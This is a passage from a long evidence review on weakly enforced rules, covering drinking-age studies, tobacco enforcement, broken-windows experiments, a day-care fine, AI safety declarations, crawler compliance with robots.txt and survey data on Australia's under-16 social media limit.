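| Traffic crashes | 79 | 46 | 0 |
| Other health and social problems | 23 | 8 | 0 |

Most of the drinking analyses found no clear effect, which may just mean that they had too few people. But if drinking ages did nothing, chance should have produced about as many results in one direction as in the other, and a split of 46 to none is very unlikely to be chance. Something else that changed at the same time could still explain it. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Adolescent Alcohol Access* (Datta Gupta and Nilsson, 2017) mentions an American analysis by Ruhm in which the effect of higher drinking ages on crashes became insignificant once he accounted for other new laws that affected road deaths.

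The evidence on college students is much weaker. Only 6 of the 64 analyses of students met Wagenaar and Toomey's standards, and none of the 6 found a significant effect. If we include the poorer studies of student drinking, three found less drinking under a higher drinking age and three found more. Wagenaar and Toomey conclude that this evidence can't show whether students respond differently. Students might, because a 19-year-old on a campus often lives near people who can legally buy her a drink.

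The limits seem to have worked even though alcohol was easy to buy. In the tests that Wagenaar and Toomey reviewed, between 44 and 97 per cent of outlets sold to young-looking buyers without asking for identification. In 2001, 94 per cent of American twelfth-graders thought alcohol was fairly or very easy to get, according to the National Academies. The share of high-school seniors who had drunk in the previous year fell from 88 per cent in 1980 to 75 per cent in 1997, according to *Preventing Impaired Driving*, so even if the limit caused the whole fall, three-quarters of seniors still drank at least once that year.

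### What happens on the 21st birthday

American drinking-age laws stop applying to a person at 21. Carpenter and Dobkin (2007), in *The Effect of Alcohol Consumption on Mortality*, compared people just under 21 with people just over it. The two groups hardly differ otherwise, so the law is the likely reason for any sudden change. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design. They found that the number of days on which people drank jumped by 21 per cent at 21, and deaths by 9 per cent. Deaths in motor accidents rose by 14 per cent, suicides by 15 per cent, and deaths from overdoses of alcohol and other alcohol-related causes by 30 per cent.

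The jump also appears in Canada, where the drinking age is 18 or 19 depending on the province. Carpenter, Dobkin and Warman (2016), in *The Mechanisms of Alcohol Control*, found that deaths rose by about 6 per cent at the legal age, almost entirely because road deaths rose by 17 per cent. They know of no other right gained at exactly that age that could explain the jump. Before reaching the legal age, 84 per cent of young people had already tried alcohol. The limit therefore reduced how much and how often they drank, but did not stop most of them from trying it.

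The jump is evidence that legal access matters, but it can't show whether the limit worked through shops or through a norm, because either would produce a jump. It does suggest that most young people have not come to think drinking is wrong at any age, since turning 21 would be unlikely to change that belief. But they may sincerely believe that people shouldn't drink before 21, just as they may believe that 12-year-olds shouldn't drive. That norm stops applying to them on the same day that shops may start serving them.

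To separate the effect of access from that of a norm, researchers would have to ask people shortly before and after they reach the drinking age how easily they can get alcohol, who gives it to them, and whether their friends and parents would mind if they drank. If drinking jumps while access stays the same, a norm becomes the better explanation. It would also help to ask where people drink. A jump in bars but not at home, where alcohol is as available as before, would suggest that the law works through sellers.

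### Austrian teenagers who could get beer but waited

*Minimum Legal Drinking Age and the Social Gradient in Binge Drinking* (Ahammer, Bauernschuster and colleagues, 2020) provides some of these data for Austria, where teenagers may buy beer and wine at 16. In a school survey, the average number of drinking days in the past week rose at 16 from about 0.7 to 1, or by 39 per cent, and the amount of pure alcohol drunk rose by about 90 per cent. Hospital admissions for alcohol intoxication in the state of Upper Austria also jumped, by 42 per cent, which suggests that the survey increase was not only due to pupils over 16 being more willing to admit to drinking.

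Access changed far less. Some 84 per cent of 15-year-olds already considered beer and wine easy to get, and that share rose only slightly at 16. In Upper Austria, test buyers under 16 succeeded in 23 per cent of 4,269 attempts to buy a bottle of vodka, for which the legal age there is 18. Three Austrian states let 16-year-olds buy spirits as well as beer and wine. Pupils in those states found spirits easier to get from 16 and pupils elsewhere did not, yet drinking rose by similar amounts in both groups.

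The share of pupils who thought it risky to have five or more drinks nearly every weekend did fall at 16, from about 70 to 60 per cent, although alcohol does not become safer at that age. Their views of daily drinking and of drugs stayed the same. Ahammer and colleagues suggest that some 15-year-olds had felt obliged to obey the law even though they could get alcohol, and that parents may also become more lenient once drinking is legal.

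This is the best evidence that a drinking age can create a norm of the form "not before 16", but it is indirect. The pupils rated danger, not what their friends or parents would approve of. Those who had started to drink more may also have persuaded themselves afterwards that it was safe. And "easy" access can mean very different things. If a 15-year-old has a 23 per cent chance of buying vodka at each shop, she has a 65 per cent chance of getting some if she tries four, but at 16 she can order a beer in the first bar she walks into. Some deterrence also ended at 16, because the authorities could send underage drinkers to counselling or community service. Ahammer and colleagues wrote in the working paper that access did not drive the effect. In the abstract of the journal version, *Minimum legal drinking age and the social gradient in binge drinking*, they wrote that access cannot fully explain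 it, which fits the evidence better.

Austria's legal smoking age was also 16 at the time, but the same survey shows no jump in smoking at that age. Perhaps the tobacco limit had never held anyone back, or perhaps the pupils who did not smoke at 15 disapproved of smoking at any age. A missing jump is therefore as ambiguous as a jump, since it could reflect either a useless limit or a fully internalised standard.

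### Denmark's first limit

Denmark allows a comparison that the United States doesn't, because Danish shops had no minimum age for buying alcohol until July 1998. Bars already had a limit of 18. The new limit for shops was 15, and the government raised it to 16 in 2004. In 2011 it set a limit of 18 for drinks of 16.5 per cent alcohol or more, partly to signal that teenagers should not drink spirits.

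Surveys by the Danish health board, which Møller analysed in 2002, show that drinking fell even among teenagers above the new limit. Between 1997 and 2001, the share of pupils who had drunk in the past month fell by 36 per cent in grades 5 to 7, where pupils are about 12 to 14, and by 17 per cent in grades 8 to 10. Shops could still serve teenagers above the limit, so something else would have to explain the fall among them, such as stricter parents, a change in what teenagers thought acceptable or an existing trend.

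However, the fall among older pupils is weak evidence of a norm. Grade 8 probably included many 14-year-olds, whom the law affected. The series includes only one survey from before the limit, so it can't show whether teenagers were already drinking less. Danes had spent 1997 arguing about sweet, ready-mixed alcoholic drinks and about a European survey that ranked their teenagers among the heaviest drinkers, and some parents may have become stricter because of that debate rather than the law. If a general trend explains the whole 17 per cent fall among older pupils, drinking in the younger group was about 23 per cent lower than it would have been without the limit. If the law's message also reached older pupils, its full effect was larger. Møller's figures are consistent with both explanations, but the general trend requires fewer assumptions.

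Datta Gupta and Nilsson (2020), in *Legal Drinking, Injury and Harm*, found that all three Danish reforms reduced injuries. In an earlier version, they estimated the reduction at about 6 per cent for the first limit and 3 or 4 per cent for the other two. They compared age groups over time. The estimated reduction for the first limit grew when they allowed each age group its own trend, so a general decline in injuries is unlikely to explain the reduction. They found no clear effect on alcohol poisonings or deaths, but both are rare at these ages.

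The second reform, which raised the limit to 16, reduced 15-year-olds' shop purchases much more than their drinking, because shops refused them alcohol and parents didn't. The share who had bought alcohol in a shop in the past month fell by almost half, from more than 40 per cent, while the share who had drunk fell by only about 5 percentage points relative to other age groups. For every four 15-year-olds who stopped buying alcohol in shops, only about one stopped drinking.

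Datta Gupta and Nilsson suggest that parents and friends supplied the rest. Danes traditionally accept drinking after a child's confirmation, a church ceremony at 14 or 15. The 1998 limit roughly matched the age at which many families already allowed drinking, while the 2004 limit conflicted with that custom. That could explain why the 1998 limit reduced drinking more, but the reason may also be that it applied to younger children, who may have had fewer friends willing to buy for them.

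Danish parents may have become stricter since. The Nordic Alcohol and Drug Policy Network describes a survey of 15- to 25-year-olds in which six in ten said their parents had let them drink before they were 16. The share was smaller among those aged 15 to 20 than among those aged 21 to 25. Some of the 15-year-olds still had months left to get permission, so the real difference is probably smaller than in the survey.

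Parents may also set an example that no law can offset, but the evidence for this is weak. In the Austrian hospital records, alcohol intoxication did not jump at 16 among teenagers who had a parent with liver cirrhosis, which often results from heavy drinking. Ahammer and colleagues conclude that the limit does not work in such families. But they had few such teenagers, and the margin of error was several times larger than the jump they found in other families, so the limit might have worked just as well in families with cirrhosis.

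### When shops comply and teenagers still smoke

Enforcement can make shops much less likely to sell alcohol to teenagers. *Alcohol purchase age limits in Europe* (Kadiri, 2014) reports that Swiss organisations began sending teenagers to try to buy alcohol in one canton in 2000 and were doing so in 25 of the country's 26 cantons by 2011. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 83.5 to 30.4 per cent over that period. The first figure comes from only 85 attempts in a single canton, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a change that large is hard to dismiss. Yet in 2011, 81 per cent of students in a survey of 36 European countries still found alcohol easy to get.

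An American trial with tobacco tested whether this kind of enforcement reaches teenagers. At the start, 68 per cent of 487 vendors sold tobacco to minors. By the end, 82 per cent of vendors obeyed the sales law in communities that had enforced it, compared with 45 per cent in those that had not. Three annual surveys, covering a total of 22,021 high-school students, showed only a small drop in how easily minors could buy tobacco and no decline in smoking.

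The likely reason is that a teenager needs only one shop that will sell to her. Suppose a town has ten shops and each has an 18 per cent chance of being willing to sell to minors. The chance that at least one will sell is about 86 per cent, and her friends will soon know which one it is. So even when compliance rises from 45 to 82 per cent, most teenagers still have a shop that will sell to them, and the others can get alcohol from an older friend.

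Later evidence was more favourable. A national American study reported by the Partnership to End Addiction found that each 1 per cent rise in merchants' compliance went with a 2 per cent fall in daily smoking among tenth-graders. The researchers also credited higher prices, bans on indoor smoking and anti-tobacco advertising, so enforcement may have contributed less than that figure suggests. The Institute of Medicine's *Public Health Implications of Raising the Minimum Age of Legal Access* (2015) describes a case in which smoking fell among 14- and 16-year-olds after retailers had to adopt plans for preventing underage sales. These results may differ from the trial's because teenagers in a single strict town can buy cigarettes in the next one, which is harder when the whole country enforces the law.

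Stricter checks may be making alcohol harder for teenagers to get in Denmark too. The share of 15-year-olds who thought beer was easy to get fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 68 per cent in 2024, according to the University of Southern Denmark. Movendi International's *Denmark raises legal age limit for higher strength alcohol* (2023) describes a plan to raise the age from 16 to 18 for drinks above 6 per cent alcohol, but this can't directly explain the fall, because 15-year-olds were already too young to buy any beer. The fall also doesn't necessarily mean that they drank less, as the 2004 reform showed.

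Shop inspections cannot stop older siblings from supplying alcohol. Böckerman, Haapanen and Jepsen (2025) found in *Coming of Age* that when an older sibling turned 18, younger brothers had more alcohol-related deaths, hospital stays after traffic accidents and suicide attempts, and younger sisters had more alcohol-related hospital stays. The law had not changed for the younger siblings, and shops still had to refuse them. The older siblings may have bought them alcohol, or may have set an example by drinking more, which would be a change in the descriptive norm at home.

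### Whether a ban makes drinking attractive

Many people think drinking ages defeat their own purpose because teenagers want what adults forbid. In *The Minimum Legal Drinking Age and Public Health*, Carpenter and Dobkin (2011) examine one version of this argument, made by the Amethyst Initiative. More than 100 American college presidents had signed this call to reconsider the limit of 21. They argued that the limit leads to more dangerous drinking than a lower age would.

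People in the United States, Canada and Austria drink more, and more heavily, once the ban no longer applies to them. If the ban were the main attraction, they should drink less. In Austria, the share of pupils who had drunk at least five drinks on one occasion in the past month rose by about 10 percentage points at 16. Carpenter and colleagues found that Canadian men became more likely to have as many as ten drinks in a day, while the change among women was mostly in days with one to five drinks. This could explain why deaths rose clearly only among men.

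A defender of the argument could reply that the ban itself causes the jump, because people who have waited for years overdo it once they can drink legally. Datta Gupta and Nilsson accept that drinking may be unusually high for a while after the legal age, but the Austrian jump lasted for many months. Studies of changes in the law also avoid this problem by comparing whole age groups under different limits, and none of Wagenaar and Toomey's 79 better analyses found that a higher age led to significantly more crashes. Conversable Economist's *The case against reducing the drinking age* (2011) reports that Carpenter and Dobkin used both kinds of evidence to estimate that lowering the American age to 18 would cause about 8 more deaths a year for every 100,000 people in the affected age group.

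The argument may still be right about some teenagers. A ban can make alcohol more exciting to a rebellious 17-year-old while keeping it from several of her classmates, and the averages would show only the net effect. Each drink may also be more dangerous under a ban, if teenagers drink in cars and empty houses where no adult can help. Total deaths can still fall, because people drink less.

Austria offers little support for another version of the argument, that teenagers who start drinking early, with their parents, learn to drink sensibly. More than 40 per cent of its 14- and 15-year-olds reported drinking heavily at least once in the past month, compared with around 10 per cent of Americans of that age. But the two countries differ in much more than their drinking ages, and Austrian adults drink heavily too.

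Comparisons within the United States are more informative. *Preventing Impaired Driving* reports that Americans aged 21 to 25 who had grown up in states with a drinking age of 21 drank less than those who had grown up in other states. If the ban had only made them more eager to drink once they were allowed to, they should have drunk more. However, people in the states that kept the higher age may already have drunk less. If the limit did cause the difference, some of these young people may have learned to be cautious about alcohol in general, rather than just to avoid it before 21, though starting later could also have left them with less of a drinking habit.

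## How unenforced rules lose their force

American minimum drinking ages reduced road deaths even though police rarely arrested anyone for underage drinking. Other rules lose their effect much faster. Some West Germans stopped wearing seat belts within months of the 1976 law, and a California bar owner gave up on the smoking ban while the bar next door ignored it. People usually give one of four explanations for such failures. When people see others break a rule, they may conclude that breaking it is normal. Contempt for one bad rule may spread to others. People may treat a small penalty as a fee for breaking the rule, and they may take solemn declarations less seriously when there are too many of them.

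### Graffiti, litter and a five-euro note

In an alley in Groningen, in the Netherlands, the walls are covered with graffiti despite a sign forbidding it. A cyclist collecting her bicycle sees that people have ignored the rule. She finds a flyer tied to her handlebars, and there is no bin. If seeing the graffiti has made her care less about behaving properly, she drops the flyer, and the next cyclist finds both graffiti and litter.

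Keizer (2010), in *The spreading of disorder*, describes six field experiments of this kind, in which a hidden observer recorded what people did:

| Breach that people saw or heard | What the observer counted | Without the breach | With the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti beside a sign forbidding it | Littering | 33% | 69% |
| Bicycles locked to a fence despite a ban | Using a forbidden gap in the fence | 27% | 82% |
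| Shopping trolleys left in a car park | Littering | 30% | 58% |
| Illegal firecrackers | Littering | 52% | 80% |
| Graffiti on a postbox | Stealing a letter containing €5 | 13% | 27% |
| Litter around a postbox | Stealing a letter containing €5 | 13% | 25% |

In every case, people broke a different rule from the one they had seen broken. Keizer argues that other people's bad behaviour weakens the wish to act appropriately, which makes people more likely to act out of laziness or greed. A weaker fear of punishment is less likely to explain the littering, because the Groningen police generally tolerated littering anyway.

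The reported effects are very large, but later research casts doubt on their size. *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014) argues that the observers may have been biased and that the statistical methods made false positives more likely. Volker (2017), in *Revisiting Broken Windows*, repeated and extended the experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods and found smaller effects, which varied with the neighbourhood and the person.

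Lanfear (2017), in *Disorder in the Neighborhood*, dropped letters containing a visible $5 note near postboxes in Seattle and recorded what 2,786 passers-by did. Almost the same share stole the letter in clean surroundings (1.6 per cent) as among litter and graffiti (1.8 per cent), but the share who posted it fell from 10.0 to 6.2 per cent.

Most people in Seattle walked past the letter, whereas few did in Groningen, so it may be fairer to compare only those who picked it up. Of these, 14 per cent stole it in clean surroundings and 22 per cent in dirty ones. That looks more like the Dutch result, though the difference could be chance, and it comes from fewer people helping in dirty surroundings rather than more people stealing. A drop in helping could still harm a weakly enforced rule, because third-party enforcement depends on people who make an effort when it isn't their job.

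How far imitation can spread depends on how strongly people respond to one another. Suppose that 33 per cent of people litter where nobody else has, 69 per cent litter where everybody has, and the share rises evenly in between. If a share *x* of earlier visitors littered, the share of later visitors who litter is

0.33 + 0.36*x*

This settles at about 52 per cent, where the two shares are equal. If people respond half as strongly, it settles at about 40 per cent. Imitation makes matters worse in both cases, but the rule collapses only if people copy one another much more than this.

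Posting a rule where people are visibly breaking it could lead more people to break it. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg argue in *The reversal effect of prohibition signs* that a sign draws attention to the violation and so strengthens the bad example. Pacific Standard's *'Do Not Litter' Signs Can Be Counterproductive* quotes their advice: "Do not place prohibition signs where the rules are not enforced." Their critics point to a very similar study that did not support the claim about signs.

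Publicly repairing the damage from a broken rule may help more than preventing it. *The Importance of Demonstratively Restoring Order* (Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg, 2013) found that people were more likely to help others after seeing someone restore order than in a place that was simply tidy. A rule-maker who can't stop most breaches might therefore benefit from correcting a few publicly.

People can only imitate breaches they know about. When an employee uses a forbidden chatbot at home, her colleagues don't see it. This protects her from punishment and also keeps them from copying her, at least until they start telling each other about their chatbot use.

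### Contempt for the law, and the case of Prohibition

Lawyers have long argued that when people find a law unjust, they think less of the legal system that produced it and then feel freer to break unrelated laws. In *Flouting the Law*, Nadler (2005) found that nobody had tested this idea directly, and ran three experiments to do so.

In one experiment, 98 students read newspaper stories about three laws or bills, including a bill to let landlords search tenants' flats without a warrant. Half read versions that made the measures look just, and the rest read versions that made them look unjust. A different experimenter then asked them, supposedly for another study, how likely they were to commit eight common offences, such as parking illegally or copying software. Those who had read the unjust versions rated themselves more likely to offend, by 0.41 standard deviations, a small to medium effect.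 However, the students were only predicting their own behaviour.

The other two experiments measured a decision. Participants read about a real case in which a young man walked away while his friend attacked a child. The friend then murdered the child. In one invented ending the young man went to prison for a year, and in the other he went unpunished. The participants then acted as jurors in an unrelated case, in which a homeless man had stolen a shopping trolley and faced life in prison because of earlier convictions. The judge's instructions made clear that the law required a guilty verdict, so Nadler counted every acquittal as defiance.

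Among students, 43 per cent acquitted the man after the unjust ending and 41 per cent after the just one, which is no real difference. Women acquitted more often after the unjust ending and men less often, which Nadler had not expected. Among 149 adults who took part online, 39 per cent acquitted him after the unjust ending and 16 per cent after the just one, compared with 24 per cent in a group that had not read about the murder. The difference between the two endings is statistically significant, but neither result differs significantly from that of the third group. The unjust ending may therefore have made people more defiant, or the just one may have made them more obedient. Some may also have acquitted him out of mercy, given the sentence.

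*Moral Spillovers* reports better evidence because it measured actual misbehaviour. People who faced an outcome that violated their moral standards were more likely to keep a pen they had borrowed, and people who recalled someone else's moral violation were more likely to cheat on a task.

All these experiments are about injustice, but an unenforced rule can still be fair. Patchy enforcement seems more likely to cause contempt than no enforcement. If a school punishes one pupil in fifty for something most pupils do, the punished pupil has good reason to think the rule unjust.

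The usual example of contempt for one law spreading to others is Prohibition, the American ban on making and selling alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Nadler quotes the legal scholar Lawrence Friedman, who repeated the common view that it "brought the whole legal system into disrepute" and then asked how much respect it had eroded, and with what consequences. Figures on drinking show only how much the ban reduced consumption. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991, from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime, that drinking fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level when Prohibition began. It climbed back to 60 or 70 per cent over the next several years, so the ban lost roughly half its effect on drinking.

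By the same estimates, Americans drank about as much just after repeal as in the last years of the ban, and took about a decade to return to the level before Prohibition. If the law alone had been holding them back, drinking should have jumped in 1933, although the Depression had also left people with less money for alcohol. None of this shows that people who drank illegally became more willing to steal or cheat on their taxes, which the argument about contempt requires.

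### A fine for late parents

A rule-maker who sees a rule losing force may be tempted to add a token penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested one at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Parents there sometimes came late to collect their children, and a teacher had to stay behind with them. After four weeks of counting, six centres, picked at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels, or just under $3, for parents who came at least ten minutes late. The centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later without explanation. Their data give these weekly averages of late pick-ups per centre:

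| | Before the fine | First four weeks of the fine | All twelve weeks of the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 12.3 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the centres dropped it. One explanation is that parents had felt they shouldn't take advantage of a generous teacher, and the fine turned her time into a service they could buy. When the fine ended, the service became free. Another is that parents had worried about some unknown punishment, such as the centre excluding their child, and learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen. They still knew this after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini could not tell which explanation was right, and only the first involves the loss of a norm.

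The notice's statement that "some parents have been coming late" may also have mattered. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, such bad news about how other people behave can cancel part of a penalty's effect. Parents who had been embarrassed about being late may have been relieved to learn that others were late too.

The centres caught every late parent, because a teacher was waiting with the child. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a small, certain penalty, and is weaker evidence about rules that people can break without being seen.

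*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment at ten centres and recorded each family's lateness. Lateness rose again under the fine, mostly among families that had often been late before, and this time it rose significantly further after the fine ended. But respondents to an online survey that described the situation said that a fine would make them more punctual and that they would become less punctual again when it ended. People may not be able to predict how a fine will change their sense of duty.

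A French town had more success. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, introduced a fine at its 32 after-school centres in 2013, and that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble lateness caused the staff, not by the cost of lateness.

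The French result can't show which of these features mattered, because the town introduced them together and there was no control group. Lateness was also much rarer there to begin with, at about 0.6 per cent of pick-ups, compared with roughly 5 per cent in Haifa. Still, the threat of exclusion is a plausible reason for the difference, since it meant parents could not treat the fine as the worst penalty.

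### Declarations that cry wolf

Governments that can't agree on penalties can still issue declarations, and they have issued many about AI. In November 2023, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Summits in Seoul and Paris produced further statements, and 88 countries and international organisations adopted another in New Delhi in 2026. The philosopher Luciano Floridi argues in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect* (2026) that each new declaration now weakens the others, much as printing money reduces the value of every note.

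In Floridi's version of Aesop's fable about the boy who cried wolf, people stop listening because nobody acts on the warnings, even though the wolf is real every time. Governments call a summit historic, no binding rule follows, and people pay less attention to the next one. They also start to see AI governance as a performance. Companies can keep signing statements without consequence while changing very little, so the next declaration has even less credibility.

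Floridi does not object to all *soft law*, meaning declarations, principles and guidelines that bind nobody. He calls it *iterative* when it leads towards binding rules, as decades of voluntary data protection principles led to the European Union's data protection law. He calls it *substitutive* when it takes the place of enforcement. An iterative text should have four features:

- a review or an expiry date
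- a timetable for a binding agreement
- specific duties for named parties
- some monitoring or reporting

Floridi thinks a text with none of these is almost certainly substitutive, and he puts the Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi statements in that category. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviews how its members apply its AI principles, which brings those principles closer to the iterative kind. He thinks companies' own safety commitments can lose credibility in the same way. Some companies have since weakened theirs.

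Floridi's evidence consists of analogies and history. He cites Shlomo Breznitz's research on false alarms, in which people responded less to repeated warnings when nothing happened afterwards. He also cites internet companies' attempts to regulate themselves between 2004 and 2019, including codes of conduct at Facebook and advisory councils at Google. He took part in the initiatives he names, and concludes with regret that none of them really changed how the companies' leaders behaved.

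This history shows that the codes failed, but not that each new code weakened the others, because the first may have been as ineffective as the tenth. To show inflation, researchers would have to find that early declarations changed behaviour or expectations more than later ones did. They could, for instance, ask officials and companies after each summit how likely they think binding rules are. Floridi says his argument would be wrong if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely. His best example of success took decades, so three years of AI summits may be too short a test, though he replies that AI develops too fast for governments to wait that long.

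### Crawlers that ignore robots.txt

A *crawler* is a program that downloads web pages in bulk, for example to build a search engine or train an AI model. Since 1994, website owners have been able to post a file called robots.txt that lists the pages they want crawlers to leave alone. A crawler that ignores the file can still download those pages. Search engines long had a reputation for respecting it, and had good reason to, because websites gave them content and got visitors in return.

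*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports a six-month test in which nine AI crawlers visited the researchers' websites uninvited. Seven obeyed robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid, including the bulk crawlers run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. A second OpenAI crawler, which fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, visited once without reading the file, although it obeyed in a separate test. Of 23 third-party crawlers, 20 never read the file. Most of the crawlers that obeyed belong to well-known companies and identify themselves by name, so website owners can recognise a breach and complain about it publicly.

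*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports that crawlers complied less as requests became stricter, from asking them to slow down to asking them to stay away completely. For the strictest request, the researchers measured compliance as robots.txt's share of all the pages each crawler fetched. A fully compliant crawler would fetch only that file and score 1.

Owners' statements were a poor guide to how their crawlers behaved. PerplexityBot complied with robots.txt fairly often, although its owner had said it would not respect the file. BrightEdge's crawler rarely complied, although BrightEdge had promised that it would.

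The size of a request matters because a crawler that slows down still gets its pages, while one that obeys a complete ban gets nothing. In the seat-belt formula, the penalty is zero and the burden of obeying has grown, since AI companies want the text and send fewer visitors back. This explains the pattern without assuming that the rule has lost force. Neither study measured compliance before the AI boom, so they can't show how much compliance, if any, has been lost.

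If the robots.txt rule is eroding, the most plausible cause is that companies see others breaking it. When the press reports that some AI crawlers ignore the file, other companies learn that their rivals may be ignoring it too. Other causes are less plausible because the file carries no fine that companies could treat as the price of ignoring it, nothing suggests that crawlers' owners despise it as unjust, and website owners are making requests rather than repeating declarations. Researchers could test this explanation by tracking the same crawlers over time to see whether they start to disobey the file after press reports of others doing so.

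The reports may also exaggerate how often crawlers disobey robots.txt. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* found that crawlers for AI assistants and AI search complied surprisingly well, almost as well as the most compliant group, the crawlers that help websites rank in search results. Companies that rely on the news may therefore overestimate how common disobedience is. Publishing compliance figures for each crawler could correct this.

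## Age limits on social media and AI chatbots

The best evidence on how online age limits work comes from Australia's limit on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since 10 December 2025. The limit does not cover AI chatbots, so any conclusion drawn from it about chatbot age limits is an inference.

Australia's law penalises platforms that fail to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts. It does not penalise children or their parents. To get a court to fine a platform, eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, has to prove that the platform did less than was reasonable, given what other steps it could have taken, how well they would have worked and what they would have cost.

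Age limits on social media are only loosely comparable to the drinking age. Howell (2025), in *Australian Social Media Regulation*, points out that a shop breaks the law whenever it sells alcohol to a minor, but a platform may show videos to a 13-year-old who has no account. WhatsApp, Discord, Roblox and Pinterest are exempt, which Howell likens to regulating pubs and bottle shops while leaving out wineries and breweries.

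### What changed in three months

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) reports on 803 children aged 10 to 15 and one parent of each. eSafety surveyed them in November and December 2025, before the law took effect, and again in March and April 2026.

| | Before the law | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Children with an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Children who had used one in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
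| Children who thought most kids their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Children who thought kids without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Parents who thought accounts were common among their child's peers | 73.4% | 60.0% |
| Parents who felt pressure to conform to what others allow | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Parents who worried that their child would be left out | 27.7% | 28.4% |
| Parents who supported the law | 68.6% | 68.1% |
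| Parents unaware that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

All these changes are statistically significant except those in parents' worry and in their support for the law. The last row covers only parents whose children said they had used social media.

The share of children with an account fell by a fifth, but the share using the platforms fell by only a twentieth. About 13 per cent of the children had an account only at the first survey. Roughly three-quarters of that group were still using the platforms at the second, perhaps by watching without logging in or by borrowing a sibling's account. Another 5 per cent of the children had an account only at the second survey. About three in five children said they used social media at least daily, the same share as before the law.

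eSafety had no comparison group, so nobody knows what these children would have done without the law. Children tend to open accounts as they get older, and these were about four months older at the second survey, so the law may have prevented more accounts than the fall suggests. But some children may have hidden their accounts from the survey once the government had said they shouldn't have them, much as some American crash survivors told police they had worn a seat belt when they hadn't.

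### How children kept their accounts

Platforms closed many of the accounts that disappeared, but not all of them. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) describes an earlier survey of 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15. Among parents whose child had lost at least one account, 44 per cent said that the platform had deactivated it. But 36 per cent said that the child had closed an account, and 27 per cent that a parent had. (Parents could give more than one reason.)

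Some children and parents closed accounts themselves, which is the best evidence that Australia's law did more than block access. But some of them may have done so only because they expected the platform to close the account anyway, and others soon returned. One parent told eSafety that a child had deleted the apps and then gone back to them "sneakily behind our backs".

The barrier had large gaps. eSafety asked the 357 children who still had accounts at three months how they had kept them, and they could choose several answers:

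| How children kept an account | Share |
|---|---|
| The platform had not asked them to confirm their age | 50.2% |
| The account gave their age as 16 or over | 37.1% |
| The platform's check got their age wrong | 18.2% |
| They used another trick, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% |
| Their parents helped | 10.9% |
| They used a VPN, which can hide what country a user is in | 7.4% |

A platform can check a user's age by asking for a passport, having a bank confirm it, estimating it from a photograph of the user's face, or inferring it from the account's activity. Estimates are least useful close to the limit, because a 15-year-old often looks and behaves like a 16-year-old. eSafety found that some platforms made this worse by letting children repeat the same check until they passed. If a face scan wrongly passed a 15-year-old one time in five, and each attempt were independent,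 she would have a 67 per cent chance of passing within five attempts. The chance is probably lower in practice because her face stays the same, though she can change the lighting or her make-up. eSafety also found that some platforms had encouraged children who had already given an age under 16 to take an age check.

Only 31 per cent of children had ever had their face scanned to check their age, according to a commercial survey by the data company Pureprofile reported in AdNews' *Most under 16's remain online, despite social media ban* (2026). Close to half of those children said they had managed to pass as over 16. On these figures, face scans correctly identified only about one in six of the children surveyed as too young.

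Parents seem to have helped their children get around the age limit less than Danish parents did when shops stopped selling alcohol to 15-year-olds. eSafety suggests that children rarely needed workarounds because keeping an account was easy. If platforms start checking everyone's age, more children will have a reason to ask their parents for help, and parents may start giving it more often. It will then become clearer how many parents want the limit to apply to their own child.

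### What families believed about other families

The share of children who thought most of their peers use social media fell by 11 percentage points, while actual use fell by 4. Norm signalling would produce this pattern. eSafety suggests that conversations at home, at school and in the media may have changed these beliefs more than the loss of accounts did.

The parents' figures may have a simpler explanation, which is that parents noticed some of their children's friends had lost accounts. Parents were asked about accounts, and the share who thought accounts were common fell by 13 points while account-holding fell by 10. Children were asked about use, and four in five were still using a restricted platform. Those who stopped believing that most of their peers used social media had therefore become less accurate, unless they took "use" to mean having an account. Even a mistaken belief of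 this kind can make a child feel less pressure to join in.

All of these are descriptive norms. eSafety did not ask families what they thought other people approved of, so the surveys can't test Albanese's comparison with the drinking age, which was about approval. When asked the right age for a social media account, children said 13.6 on average and parents about 15. But eSafety asked this only after the law took effect, so the answers can't show whether the law changed anyone's mind. They also don't measure what parents believe other parents think.

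The surveys are a better test of Albanese's promise that children without social media would no longer be the odd ones out. Fewer children thought that those without it were missing out, and fewer parents felt pressure to conform, but parents were just as worried as before that their child would be left out if they didn't follow other parents. That worry would have to shrink before a mother who allows an app for the sake of her daughter's friendships would refuse it. The surveys also give a rough idea of how many parents a shared expectation could influence. Before the law, only about a quarter of parents felt pressure to conform or worried about exclusion, depending on the question, so most may have been deciding for other reasons.

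The cause of the change in beliefs is also unclear. The government had launched a national publicity campaign on 19 October 2025, and by the first survey 96 per cent of parents and 92 per cent of children already knew about the law, so news of it can't easily explain a change that came afterwards. Between the two surveys, the law took effect and some children lost accounts. Other governments were also considering age limits, and lawsuits against social media companies were in the news. Researchers could have estimated how much of the change would have happened without the law by surveying families in a country without a limit during the same months.

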